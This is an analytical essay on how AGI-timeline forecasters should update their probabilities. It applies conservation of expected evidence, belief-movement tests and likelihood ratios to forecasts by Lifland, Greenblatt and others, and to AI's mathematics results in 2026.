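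*Somewhat against "just update all the way"* objects more broadly to the advice in its title, arguing that a small rise every year can be reasonable if there is always a small chance of a large fall. For example, a forecaster might think AI will reach AGI by the end of 2036 unless progress hits a wall, and give a wall a 10% chance each year. With ten years to go, the chance of AGI by then is 35%. Each year without a wall raises it, to 39%, then 43%, then 48%, and eventually to 100%. The forecaster can therefore raise the estimate ten years in a row without making a mistake. Going straight to 100% after the third rise would be wrong, since there is still a 52% chance of a wall.

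A reply to that post points out that a steady trend can also come from counting the same evidence repeatedly. If several people announce in turn that a technical argument has convinced them, a forecaster who updates a little each time may update too far, because all the announcements rest on one argument. The remedy is to undo some of the updating, and extrapolating the trend would make the error worse. AGI forecasters are especially prone to this error because they follow each other's forecasts closely.

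*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* extrapolates from other people's updates. Everyone in its record who updated between January and April 2026 moved toward an earlier date, and the author takes this as a reason to do the same. It is a good reason only if those people know something the author doesn't. The same method would have given the opposite advice a year earlier, since only one person in the record, Benjamin Todd, moved to an earlier date during 2025.

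### Two tests for a series of forecasts

Conservation of expected evidence limits how often a forecast can rise a long way. Suppose a forecaster gives a hypothesis an 8% probability and might later raise it to 50%. By their own estimate, the hypothesis is true in half of the cases where they ever reach 50%. Half the chance of reaching 50% therefore can't be more than 8%, so that chance can't be more than 16%. More generally, Carlsmith says nobody should think there is more than a 1/x chance that their probability will ever grow x-fold.

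| Probability of AGI or transformative AI by 2036 | Greatest chance of ever reaching 50% | Greatest chance of ever reaching 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (Davidson, 2021) | 16% | 9% |
| 15% (Cotra, 2020) | 30% | 17% |
| 20% (Lifland, 2022) | 40% | 22% |
| 35% (Cotra, 2022) | 70% | 39% |

Davidson's 8% is only a starting point, so his row applies to someone who adopted it as their complete forecast.

Another test measures how much a forecast moves in total. The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, square each change in a probability and add up the squares. If the question eventually resolves, the expected total for a coherent forecaster who starts at p is

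$$p(1-p)$$

This follows from the same rule. Because the average change is zero, the average squared change at each step equals the increase in the average squared probability. Adding up the steps leaves only the final value minus the initial one. The final probability is 1 or 0, and each equals its own square, so the final value is p. The initial value is p², so the total is p − p², or p(1 − p).

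A forecaster who starts at 8% should expect their squared updates to total 0.074 by the time the question resolves. A single jump from 8% to 50% contributes 0.42², or 0.176, more than twice that total. At 50%, the forecaster should expect another 0.25 before the question resolves, which brings the total to 0.43.

This doesn't prove a mistake, because totals vary a lot around their average. Most coherent forecasts that start at 8% drift down to zero with little movement, and a few move a great deal. Since the total can't be negative, an average of 0.074 allows a total of 0.43 or more up to 17% of the time. Rejecting coherence at the usual 5% level with this simple bound would require a total of at least 1.47, which takes nine moves between 8% and 50%. Augenblick and Rabin warn that such bounds are very conservative. For a forecaster who starts at 50%, the simplest cutoff is 5, but their simulations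 suggest the true one is closer to 1.3.

The two tests detect different problems. If a forecaster climbs from 8% to 50% in 42 steps of one percentage point, the total movement by then is only 0.004, so the movement test shows nothing unusual. The probability of ever reaching 50% is still at most 16%, because that limit doesn't depend on the route. The movement test is more useful for forecasts that swing back and forth.

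A forecast that hardly moves is difficult to fault. Thomas Kwa, in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, calculates that a forecast moving one point at a time needs an average of 2,500 moves to reach 0% or 100% if it starts at 50%, and 736 if it starts at 8%. But a reply notes that the pattern of updates depends on how the evidence arrives. If the only informative event is AGI's arrival, a coherent forecast changes slightly each week and then perhaps jumps once. Augenblick and Rabin show that a single series of forecasts can't be judged incoherent merely because it moved too little.

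In practice, too much movement seems to be more common than too little. Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to 3,408 people's forecasts of 291 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than coherent updating would produce. People whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to move too much again in the second half. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, add that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If AGI forecasters are similar, they may overreact to each new benchmark score and underreact to the whole record since 2020.

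### What one violation shows

A coherent forecaster who starts at 8% has at most a 16% chance of moving to 50%. If forecasters who ignore foreseeable evidence make that move half the time, the likelihood ratio in favour of a mistake is about 3. That is meaningful evidence, but the forecaster may well have been honestly surprised. Attention also goes to the people who changed their minds most, and among 20 coherent forecasters with separate evidence, up to about three could be expected to go from 8% to 50%.

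Even when there was a mistake, the test can't show whether the 8% was too low or the 50% is too high. The forecaster may also have changed their model or their definition of AGI, which can move the number without any new evidence about AI. Carlsmith therefore warns against holding a new estimate down to make it look consistent with an old one. If the old number was wrong, he would rather people said "oops" and corrected it.

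He also doubts that people always have well-formed expectations about their future estimates. Someone pressed for the chance that the next president will be a potato might say 1 in 10⁵⁰ and then, a second later, 1 in 10⁴⁰. The estimate has risen ten-billion-fold, but only because the person made up both numbers. Some philosophers question the rule itself. *Contra Kevin Dorst’s Rational Polarization* defends it against Dorst, an MIT professor who argues that people can rationally expect their beliefs to move in a particular direction on average.

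When many forecasters move together, this adds little evidence that they should have seen their updates coming. If three coherent forecasters at 8% had entirely separate evidence, the chance that all of them would reach 50% would be at most 0.4%. If they all followed the same benchmarks and read them the same way, it could be as high as 16%, even for a hundred forecasters. Augenblick and Rabin allowed for this by treating forecasts of the same event as related when they calculated their margins of error, but they had 291 events, whereas all forecasts of AGI concern one. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* notes that different people may be answering each time, so an average can move even when nobody has changed their mind.

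An overconfident forecaster can also seem to have been ahead of the crowd. In Lewis's example, the crowd correctly gives each of ten events a 90% chance, while an overconfident forecaster gives each 99%. Nine of the events happen, and each time the crowd moves toward the forecaster. The tenth doesn't happen, and the penalty is large enough to make the forecaster's overall score worse than the crowd's. Since 2021 many forecasts have moved toward Kokotajlo's early dates. He may well have understood AI better than most, but this is one unresolved question, and an overconfident forecaster could have the same record so far.

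### Why median dates can drift

Conservation of expected evidence applies to the probability of a fixed claim, such as that AGI will arrive by 2036, but not to median dates, the form in which most people publish their AGI forecasts.

Forecasters can expect their median date for AGI to move later without having made a mistake. Someone who gives AGI a fixed 5% chance each year, for example, always has a median about 14 years away. Each year without AGI moves that median one year later, and the forecaster knows in advance that this will almost certainly happen. Under Davidson's rule, each year without AGI moves the median two years later.

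A median can also tend predictably to move earlier. Suppose a forecaster gives a 45% chance that AGI arrives in 2032 and a 55% chance that it arrives in 2070, so the median is 2070. A coming test result is equally likely to raise the 45% to 51% or lower it to 39%. The first outcome moves the median to 2032, and the second leaves it at 2070. On average, the median moves 19 years earlier, while the probability of arrival in 2032 stays at 45%. So a large shift in someone's median may come from a change of only a few percentage points in their probabilities.

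Average dates do obey the rule, but they aren't much help here. Under Davidson's rule the average date is infinite, because the chance that AGI still hasn't arrived shrinks so slowly. Augenblick and Rabin also prove that any series of average values, however erratic, could be quite likely for some coherent forecaster. To test a published series of dates, one must first convert it into probabilities for a fixed year.

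### Undoing the updates

In 2022 the forum user porby suggested a check that doesn't need a series of forecasts. A forecaster starts from their current belief, undoes the updates they think the evidence justified, and asks whether they would have held the belief that remains. If that earlier belief looks too extreme, something is wrong with the current one.

A forecaster can undo an update by dividing their current odds by the likelihood ratio. Take someone who gives AGI by 2036 an 8% chance today and says that progress since 2020 was ten times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. Undoing that update takes the 8% down to 0.9%. Six years without AGI also lowered the probability, and undoing that update, with the ratio of 0.61 from Davidson's calendar-year rule, brings the estimate for 2020 to 1.4%. If this person would actually have said 8% in 2020, the same evidence should have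 raised their estimate to about 35% by now. Either they don't really think the progress was such strong evidence, or they haven't fully updated on it.

porby, whose own median was around 2030 by then, suspected that many people with late dates had never tracked their probabilities. They had begun thinking about the question after some surprising progress and settled on a number that didn't sound too crazy. The check can expose this, but it depends on an honest memory of what one used to think. Someone who wants to keep today's number can always decide that they were a great sceptic in 2020, so it works best with a written record.

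### Testing Lifland's forecasts

The AI Futures Project's history of its forecasts includes such a record for Lifland. In 2021 he roughly thought that transformative AI had a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036. By July 2022 he put the chance at about 20%. By mid-2024 his median for AGI was 2035, which implies slightly more than 50% by 2036. The milestones aren't identical, so the comparison is approximate.

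If "more than 10%" meant 10%, a coherent forecaster had at most a 20% chance of ever reaching 50%. If it meant 15%, the limit was 30%. Starting from his July 2022 estimate of 20%, the limit was 40%. His total movement (the sum of his squared changes) in going from 10% to 20% to 50% was 0.10, slightly more than the 0.09 he should have expected before the question resolved. On average, another 0.25 was still to come, which would bring the total to 0.35. A coherent forecaster who started at 10% would move that much at most 26% of the time. His later changes probably added only a few hundredths. Neither test gives good grounds for calling him incoherent, but both give some reason to suspect that his first estimate was too low.

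porby's check helps to explain why it might have been. Going from 10% to 50% takes a combined likelihood ratio of 9, of which a factor of 4 came after July 2022. Lifland cites faster progress than he expected, including GPT-4. But he also says that in 2021 he was discounting short timelines because he thought people drawn to AI safety were biased toward them. If he later dropped some of that discount, part of the ninefold change corrected his starting point and didn't come from AI progress at all.

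Extrapolating his revisions would not have helped. By April 2025 he had moved his median earlier five times in a row, but he then moved it later twice, in July and November of that year.

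## How large an update do the arguments support?

A forecaster who has learned only that time has passed and computing power has grown would now give AGI roughly a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2036. (Davidson's three ways of counting trials give about 2.6%, 5% and 7.5%.) Everything else that AI has done since 2020 has to enter through a likelihood ratio:

| Likelihood ratio | AGI by 2036 | Greatest possible chance of this progress if AGI doesn't arrive by 2036 |
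|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 100% |
| 3 | 14% | 33% |
| 10 | 34% | 10% |
| 19 | 50% | 5% |
| 30 | 61% | 3% |

The last column follows because no probability can exceed 100%. If the progress was 30 times as likely with AGI near as with AGI further away, its probability with AGI further away was at most 1 in 30. So anyone who goes from 5% to 61% is claiming that, in at least 29 of every 30 possible histories where AGI is more than ten years away, AI in 2026 would have been less impressive than it is. With a ratio of 3, this only has to be true in at least two of every three.

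Those histories include some where AGI arrives in 2040 or 2050, and in many of them AI would probably look very capable by now. Davidson's combined figures give about a 12% chance that AGI arrives between 2037 and 2100, and this has hardly changed with time. Suppose this much progress was equally likely whenever AGI arrives this century, and impossible if it doesn't arrive by 2100. The likelihood ratio is then 95/12, or 7.9, and the probability of AGI by 2036 rises to 29%. Evidence that only shows AGI is coming this century can't raise this forecaster's probability above 29%. To reach 50%, the evidence also has to favour arrival within ten years over arrival in, say, 2055.

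Current forecasts imply very different ratios. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts in effect gave about 16% for 2036 this spring, which a ratio of 3.6 would produce. The Metaculus median of February 2033 would require a ratio above 19. Neither group necessarily started from Davidson's prior, but the gap gives a rough idea of how much informed people disagree.

### The case for a large update

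In 2022 porby, the forum user with a median of around 2030, argued for a very large update based on what GPT-3 could do despite its limits. GPT-3 performed a fixed number of steps to produce each word fragment and retained nothing except the text so far. It therefore couldn't divide arbitrarily large numbers in one go, because longer numbers need more steps. Yet it could write working code and fairly consistent stories. porby concluded that much of what people call intelligence may be simpler than almost anyone had assumed.

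The same design also worked on very different tasks. DeepMind's Gato used a single network for 604 tasks, including controlling a robot. It had about 0.2% as many parameters as Google's largest language model of the time. A different kind of network had apparently matched the standard design at similar sizes, so there seemed to be several ways to reach the same abilities, and progress wouldn't stop if one of them failed. Researchers were still finding improvements by trying simple changes, often without knowing why they worked. porby took all this as a sign that the field wasn't close to its limits.

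Each of these observations would be fairly surprising if AGI needed decades of new insights, and less so if researchers already had roughly the right method. Some of porby's expectations have since come true. The obvious obstacle in 2022 was a shortage of training text, which porby expected researchers to get around quickly. porby also expected models to gain a lot from working through problems in small steps. Reasoning models do this, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers lets them practice without more human-written text.

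The point about effort has held up less well. Since 2022, progress has come with a huge rise in spending on computing power. That progress is weaker evidence that AGI is easy to build if it depends on such rapid growth in spending, which can't continue for long.

### Revising the forecast with each release

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has instead made several smaller updates, in both directions. At the start of 2025 he gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. He thought a big increase in reinforcement learning might bring METR's time horizon to eight hours by that summer. GPT-5 came out in August with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt lowered his estimate to 15%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 0.53. His probability for the start of 2033 fell less, from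 50% to 45%.

Then two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2, beat his expectations. He updated only slightly, since some releases will always be unusually good. But Opus 4.6 beat his expectations again, and he saw AI agents complete software projects that would take people months or years. By March 2026 he had raised the 15% to just under 30%, which multiplied the odds by a little over 2.

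The two updates nearly cancel. Over 14 months of fast progress, the forecaster's probability for the same date rose from 25% to just under 30%, a combined ratio of about 1.2. That ratio doesn't apply directly to AGI by 2036, because his forecast uses a different milestone and deadline. But it shows that even rapid progress can move a forecaster very little if he already thought such progress likely.

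Greenblatt's lower estimate in 2025 now looks like an overreaction. His forecast of steady progress implied a one-week time horizon in about mid-2027, and GPT-6 Astra reached roughly that in September 2026. According to Redwood Research, he also underestimated how much longer time horizons would be on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He had expected them to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but now thinks they are around 20 times as long and that well over 100 times is plausible. So a good part of the unexpected progress was on the kind of work where AI was already strongest.

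### The case for a small update

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski debate how much to conclude from such successes. Both worry about the risks of AI and want AGI research to stop. Demski started with a 50% to 60% probability of superintelligence by 2030, while Benson-Tilsen's was about 1% or less.

Benson-Tilsen thinks most people make only half of the right update when a language model does something impressive. They conclude that the model is more intelligent than they expected, but not that the task needs less general intelligence than they expected. He calls this second conclusion the "missing update".

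Suppose a forecaster in 2020 gave AGI a 5% chance of arriving by 2036. The forecaster also thought that AI able to talk fluently about any subject by 2026 was 80% likely if AGI would arrive by 2036, and 20% likely if it wouldn't. Seeing such AI would then raise the 5% to 17%, because it was four times as likely in the first case as in the second. But the forecaster then learns that the model was trained on a large share of everything people have written, and decides that this would probably have worked even with AGI far off. If the 20% should have been 60%, the ratio is only 1.3 and the 5% rises to 6.6%.

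Benson-Tilsen thinks AGI is far off because it probably needs several ideas about how minds learn, and he sees no strong evidence that researchers have most of them. He doesn't think the training data contains these ideas either. Mathematicians, for example, publish proofs but rarely describe the false starts and half-formed thoughts that led to them, so the data includes their results but very little about how they found them.

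Demski compares AI progress to water rising ever faster behind a dam. It is now several feet deep, and he worries that it will soon overflow. Benson-Tilsen replies that the recent rise came from another dam upstream, the stock of human writing, which has just opened all the way and can't open any further. He also imagines someone who sees the number of horses pulling a carriage double three times, from one to eight, and predicts that horses will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but only because people invented engines.

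Demski replies that overcoming one obstacle to AGI may help overcome the next. Even an AI with no ideas of its own could combine all the existing ideas in AI research and turn them into working code. He describes a professor whose vision takes generations of students 30 years to implement, and asks what would happen if that took a few weeks. Benson-Tilsen agrees that this would speed up research, but probably by no more than a factor of two for the research that matters. He argues that most people never have the kind of idea he thinks AGI needs, and that extra free time doesn't reliably produce one.

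By the end, Demski had lowered his estimate to about 30%. The argument had persuaded him that AGI would arrive by 2030 only if one or two more big advances in training were enough, or if larger training runs alone produced it before the money ran out. He also said that if only the size of training runs changed, he would give superintelligence by 2030 no more than a 10% chance.

Bill Benzon makes the related point that a breakthrough can reveal how much remains unknown. This can offset much of the good news. In the earlier example of a staged project, completing four stages in six years gave a 30% chance of AGI within ten years if three stages remained. If completing the fourth reveals that five remain, the chance falls to 7%, even though researchers are moving just as fast. Recent AI progress may have revealed something similar, since AI has solved famous problems but still falls short at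 ordinary jobs, which many people in 2020 would have guessed were easier.

### What the mathematics of 2026 tested

Benson-Tilsen was reluctant to turn his view into forecasts, but he named three things that language models probably wouldn't do in the next few years:

- come up with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own
- do insightful science without help
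- match the models of 2025 after training on 300 times less data.

AI's success with research problems counts against the simplest version of his argument, in which models can do only what people have already shown them. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posed ten questions from their own research. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), they picked questions whose answers were unlikely to be in any training data. Within a week, AI models had solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help. The models can't simply have copied those answers, though they may have combined techniques they had seen elsewhere.

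The famous results are harder to classify. Leech and colleagues tentatively suggest that there is little new in OpenAI's October proof about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. The proof introduces a new sieve (a method for sifting out numbers such as primes), but its stated contribution is making two existing methods work together.

Another manuscript in the same release seems to have needed more imagination. It concerns whether any procedure can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, if the equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians answered the question for whole numbers in 1970, but they couldn't extend the answer to fractions because nobody found a suitable way to pick out the whole numbers among the fractions. The new proof doesn't use one. It also relies on two other results from the release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

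The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is more impressed. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he refers to "clever new ideas" in all 372 results and has no doubt that mathematicians who understood them could do new things with them. If he is right, that would be a real problem for Benson-Tilsen's view, but this is a prediction, and mathematicians had hardly begun to read the papers.

His prediction about concepts has probably held so far. AI's best-known results in mathematics are proofs and counterexamples, not definitions that other people adopt. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) says that his own second-best theorem is very easy to prove once the preliminaries are right. An AI that could prove the theorem but would never have thought of the preliminaries would be missing most of what made the work valuable.

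The prediction about insightful science looks much weaker. By July, Epoch AI had judged that AI had autonomously made significant contributions to research mathematics. If mathematics counts as science, it is hard to call all of that work uninsightful without redefining insight. Demski had warned in 2025 that it was too easy to use "creativity" as a name for whatever AI can't do yet. There seems to be no public test of the prediction about data.

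One of Demski's complaints is now out of date. He found that when he asked a model to prove something new, it typically assumed the conclusion, and that newer models only made this mistake harder to spot. Many AI proofs now come with code that lets a computer check every step.

A reader of the dialogue proposed a different test. He thought models were bad at getting things done, noting that none had finished a Pokémon game without people adjusting its software along the way. Competence of this kind would raise his probability of short timelines to at least 75%. More specifically, he said time horizons of 8 to 16 hours on realistic software tasks would change his mind. The horizons METR measures have passed that range, but its tasks may not be realistic enough to count. Naam's comparison implies horizons of minutes on actual work inside OpenAI and Google, although at an 80% success rate.

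So each side got something wrong. If AI were missing the key ideas, it should have done well on textbook problems and badly on famous open ones, but it has done well on both. If a single method were enough for everything, progress should have been more even. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found in August that public discoveries of security flaws had sped up sharply and mathematical results somewhat, while discoveries of better solutions to optimisation problems showed no dramatic change. Computers can check answers in all three fields, so easy checking can't be the only thing that matters. (The comparison predates OpenAI's October release, and companies may be keeping discoveries to themselves.)

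On balance, AI's solutions to famous mathematics problems should raise the ratio, because people who thought AGI was far away mostly didn't expect AI to be solving such problems by 2026. But the increase should be smaller than the problems' fame suggests, because mathematics suits current training methods almost as well as any field could, and AI's failures at ordinary work also count as evidence.

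### Should repeated surprise send forecasters back to base rates?

Some people instead conclude from all these wrong forecasts that the experts don't understand AI. They think everyone should give the experts' views less weight and go back to base rates such as Davidson's.

The usual reply is that most of the surprises were in the same direction. In 2021 and 2022, forecasts of scores on language and mathematics tests were nearly all too low. A forecaster should therefore correct for that bias and not just become less certain, much as the owner of a bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too low can add three.

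This reply was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Forecasts for the end of 2025 missed in both directions. Greenblatt found GPT-5 disappointing, and Cotra's March 2026 guess about time horizons was probably too high. The main exception is mathematics, where surprises are still large and mostly in one direction.

Becoming less certain can also raise the estimate. If someone's forecast for AGI is a bell curve centred on 2060 with a standard deviation of 10 years, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, given that it hasn't arrived yet, is about 1%. If surprises persuade them to double the standard deviation without moving the centre, the chance rises to about 8%. Someone who was confident of AGI by 2030 would have to lower their estimate if they became less certain. The advice to return to base rates therefore makes sense for people whose estimates are far above the base rate, but it doesn't justify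 staying at 5%.

### Why separate results can't be multiplied

By the end of 2026 a forecaster could list dozens of impressive results and give each its own likelihood ratio. Multiplying those ratios is correct only if the results are independent once we know whether AGI is near. For two results, the general rule is

$$\text{ratio}(E_1, E_2) = \text{ratio}(E_1) \times \text{ratio}(E_2 \text{ given } E_1)$$

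The last term measures how much evidence the second result adds for someone who already knows the first. After AI has solved 30 famous problems, solving a 31st adds very little.

To see how strong the effect can be, suppose all the results depend on whether current methods can do original work, and the chance that they can is 80% if AGI arrives by 2036 and 40% if it doesn't. Suppose also that each result has a 90% chance of appearing if current methods can do original work and a 20% chance if they can't. Any one result then has a 76% chance of appearing if AGI arrives by 2036 and a 48% chance if it doesn't, a ratio of about 1.6.

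| Number of results | Ratio if multiplied as independent | Correct ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 99 | 2.0 |

Ten results should move the forecaster from 5% to 9.5%, not to the 84% that comes from multiplying their likelihood ratios as if they were independent. After a few results, the forecaster is practically sure that current methods can do original work, and further results of the same kind add almost nothing. The update then depends on how much more likely current methods were to have this ability if AGI is near (80%) than if it is not (40%). In this example, only a different kind of evidence can push the ratio above 2, however many theorems are proved.

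Real results usually share some causes but not all of them. If the evidence follows bell curves and each of n results has the same ratio r on its own, the combined ratio is

$$r^{\,n/(1+(n-1)\rho)}$$

where ρ is the correlation between any two results under either hypothesis. The exponent is the effective number of independent results, the same quantity that measures how much five similar forecasts are worth. Five results with a ratio of 3 each would give 243 if they were independent, taking 5% to 93%. With a correlation of 0.5 they give 6.2, or 25%, and with a correlation of 0.8 they give 3.7, or 16%.

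Greenblatt's second surprise could still reasonably count for more than his first, because one model may beat expectations by luck, but luck is a poor explanation for two. But if both models did well because companies had put more reinforcement learning into checkable tasks, even ten such results can't show that AI is improving at anything else.

It therefore makes sense to group the evidence by cause. The mathematical results, the coding benchmarks and most of the growth in time horizons belong mostly in one group. Revenue is partly separate, because customers also pay for help with work that nobody can easily check. The results on research judgment and ordinary professional work are the most separate, and they count against AGI being near. If we assign the successes a combined likelihood ratio of 6 and these weaknesses a ratio of 0.6, multiplying the two gives 3.6 for the whole record.

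### A defensible range

A forecaster can build a single likelihood ratio for the whole record of AI progress since 2020 by estimating how likely that record was in each of three cases: AGI by 2036, AGI later this century, and AGI after that or never. The table gives these cases prior weights of 5%, 12% and 83%. Its estimates of how likely the record was in each case are judgments that make some allowance for selection and cover AI's failures as well as its successes.

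| What the progress mainly shows | Chance of it if AGI by 2036 | If AGI from 2037 to 2100 | If later or never | Likelihood ratio | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good at work that computers can check | 50% | 40% | 20% | 2.2 | 10% |
| Current methods are a large part of what AGI needs | 50% | 30% | 8% | 4.6 | 20% |
| Current methods lead to AGI, and AI is speeding up the rest | 50% | 15% | 2% | 14 | 42% |

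Ratios from about 2 to about 14 therefore seem defensible. The low end depends on Benson-Tilsen's assumption that AGI needs ideas that success at checkable work doesn't supply. A ratio much below 2 would imply that AI this good by 2026 was quite likely even if AGI was generations away. Hardly anyone who expected AGI to take that long said beforehand that AI this good was likely by 2026. Even at the end of 2024, the typical AI researcher thought AI was decades away from solving a problem like Navier–Stokes.

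The high end depends on AI speeding up AI research so much that the remaining obstacles are overcome within years. Without that assumption, it is hard to explain why the progress should be more than three times as likely with AGI by 2036 as with AGI later this century. The best evidence for the assumption is METR's report on Anthropic, most of which outsiders can't check. With the same prior weights, a ratio of 30 would require the progress to be at least 3.8 times as likely with AGI by 2036 as with AGI later this century, even if the progress was impossible in the "later or never" case. If the progress had a 1% chance in that case and a 50% chance with AGI by 2036, the factor would have to be about eight. The public evidence doesn't seem to distinguish AGI by 2036 from AGI later this century that strongly.
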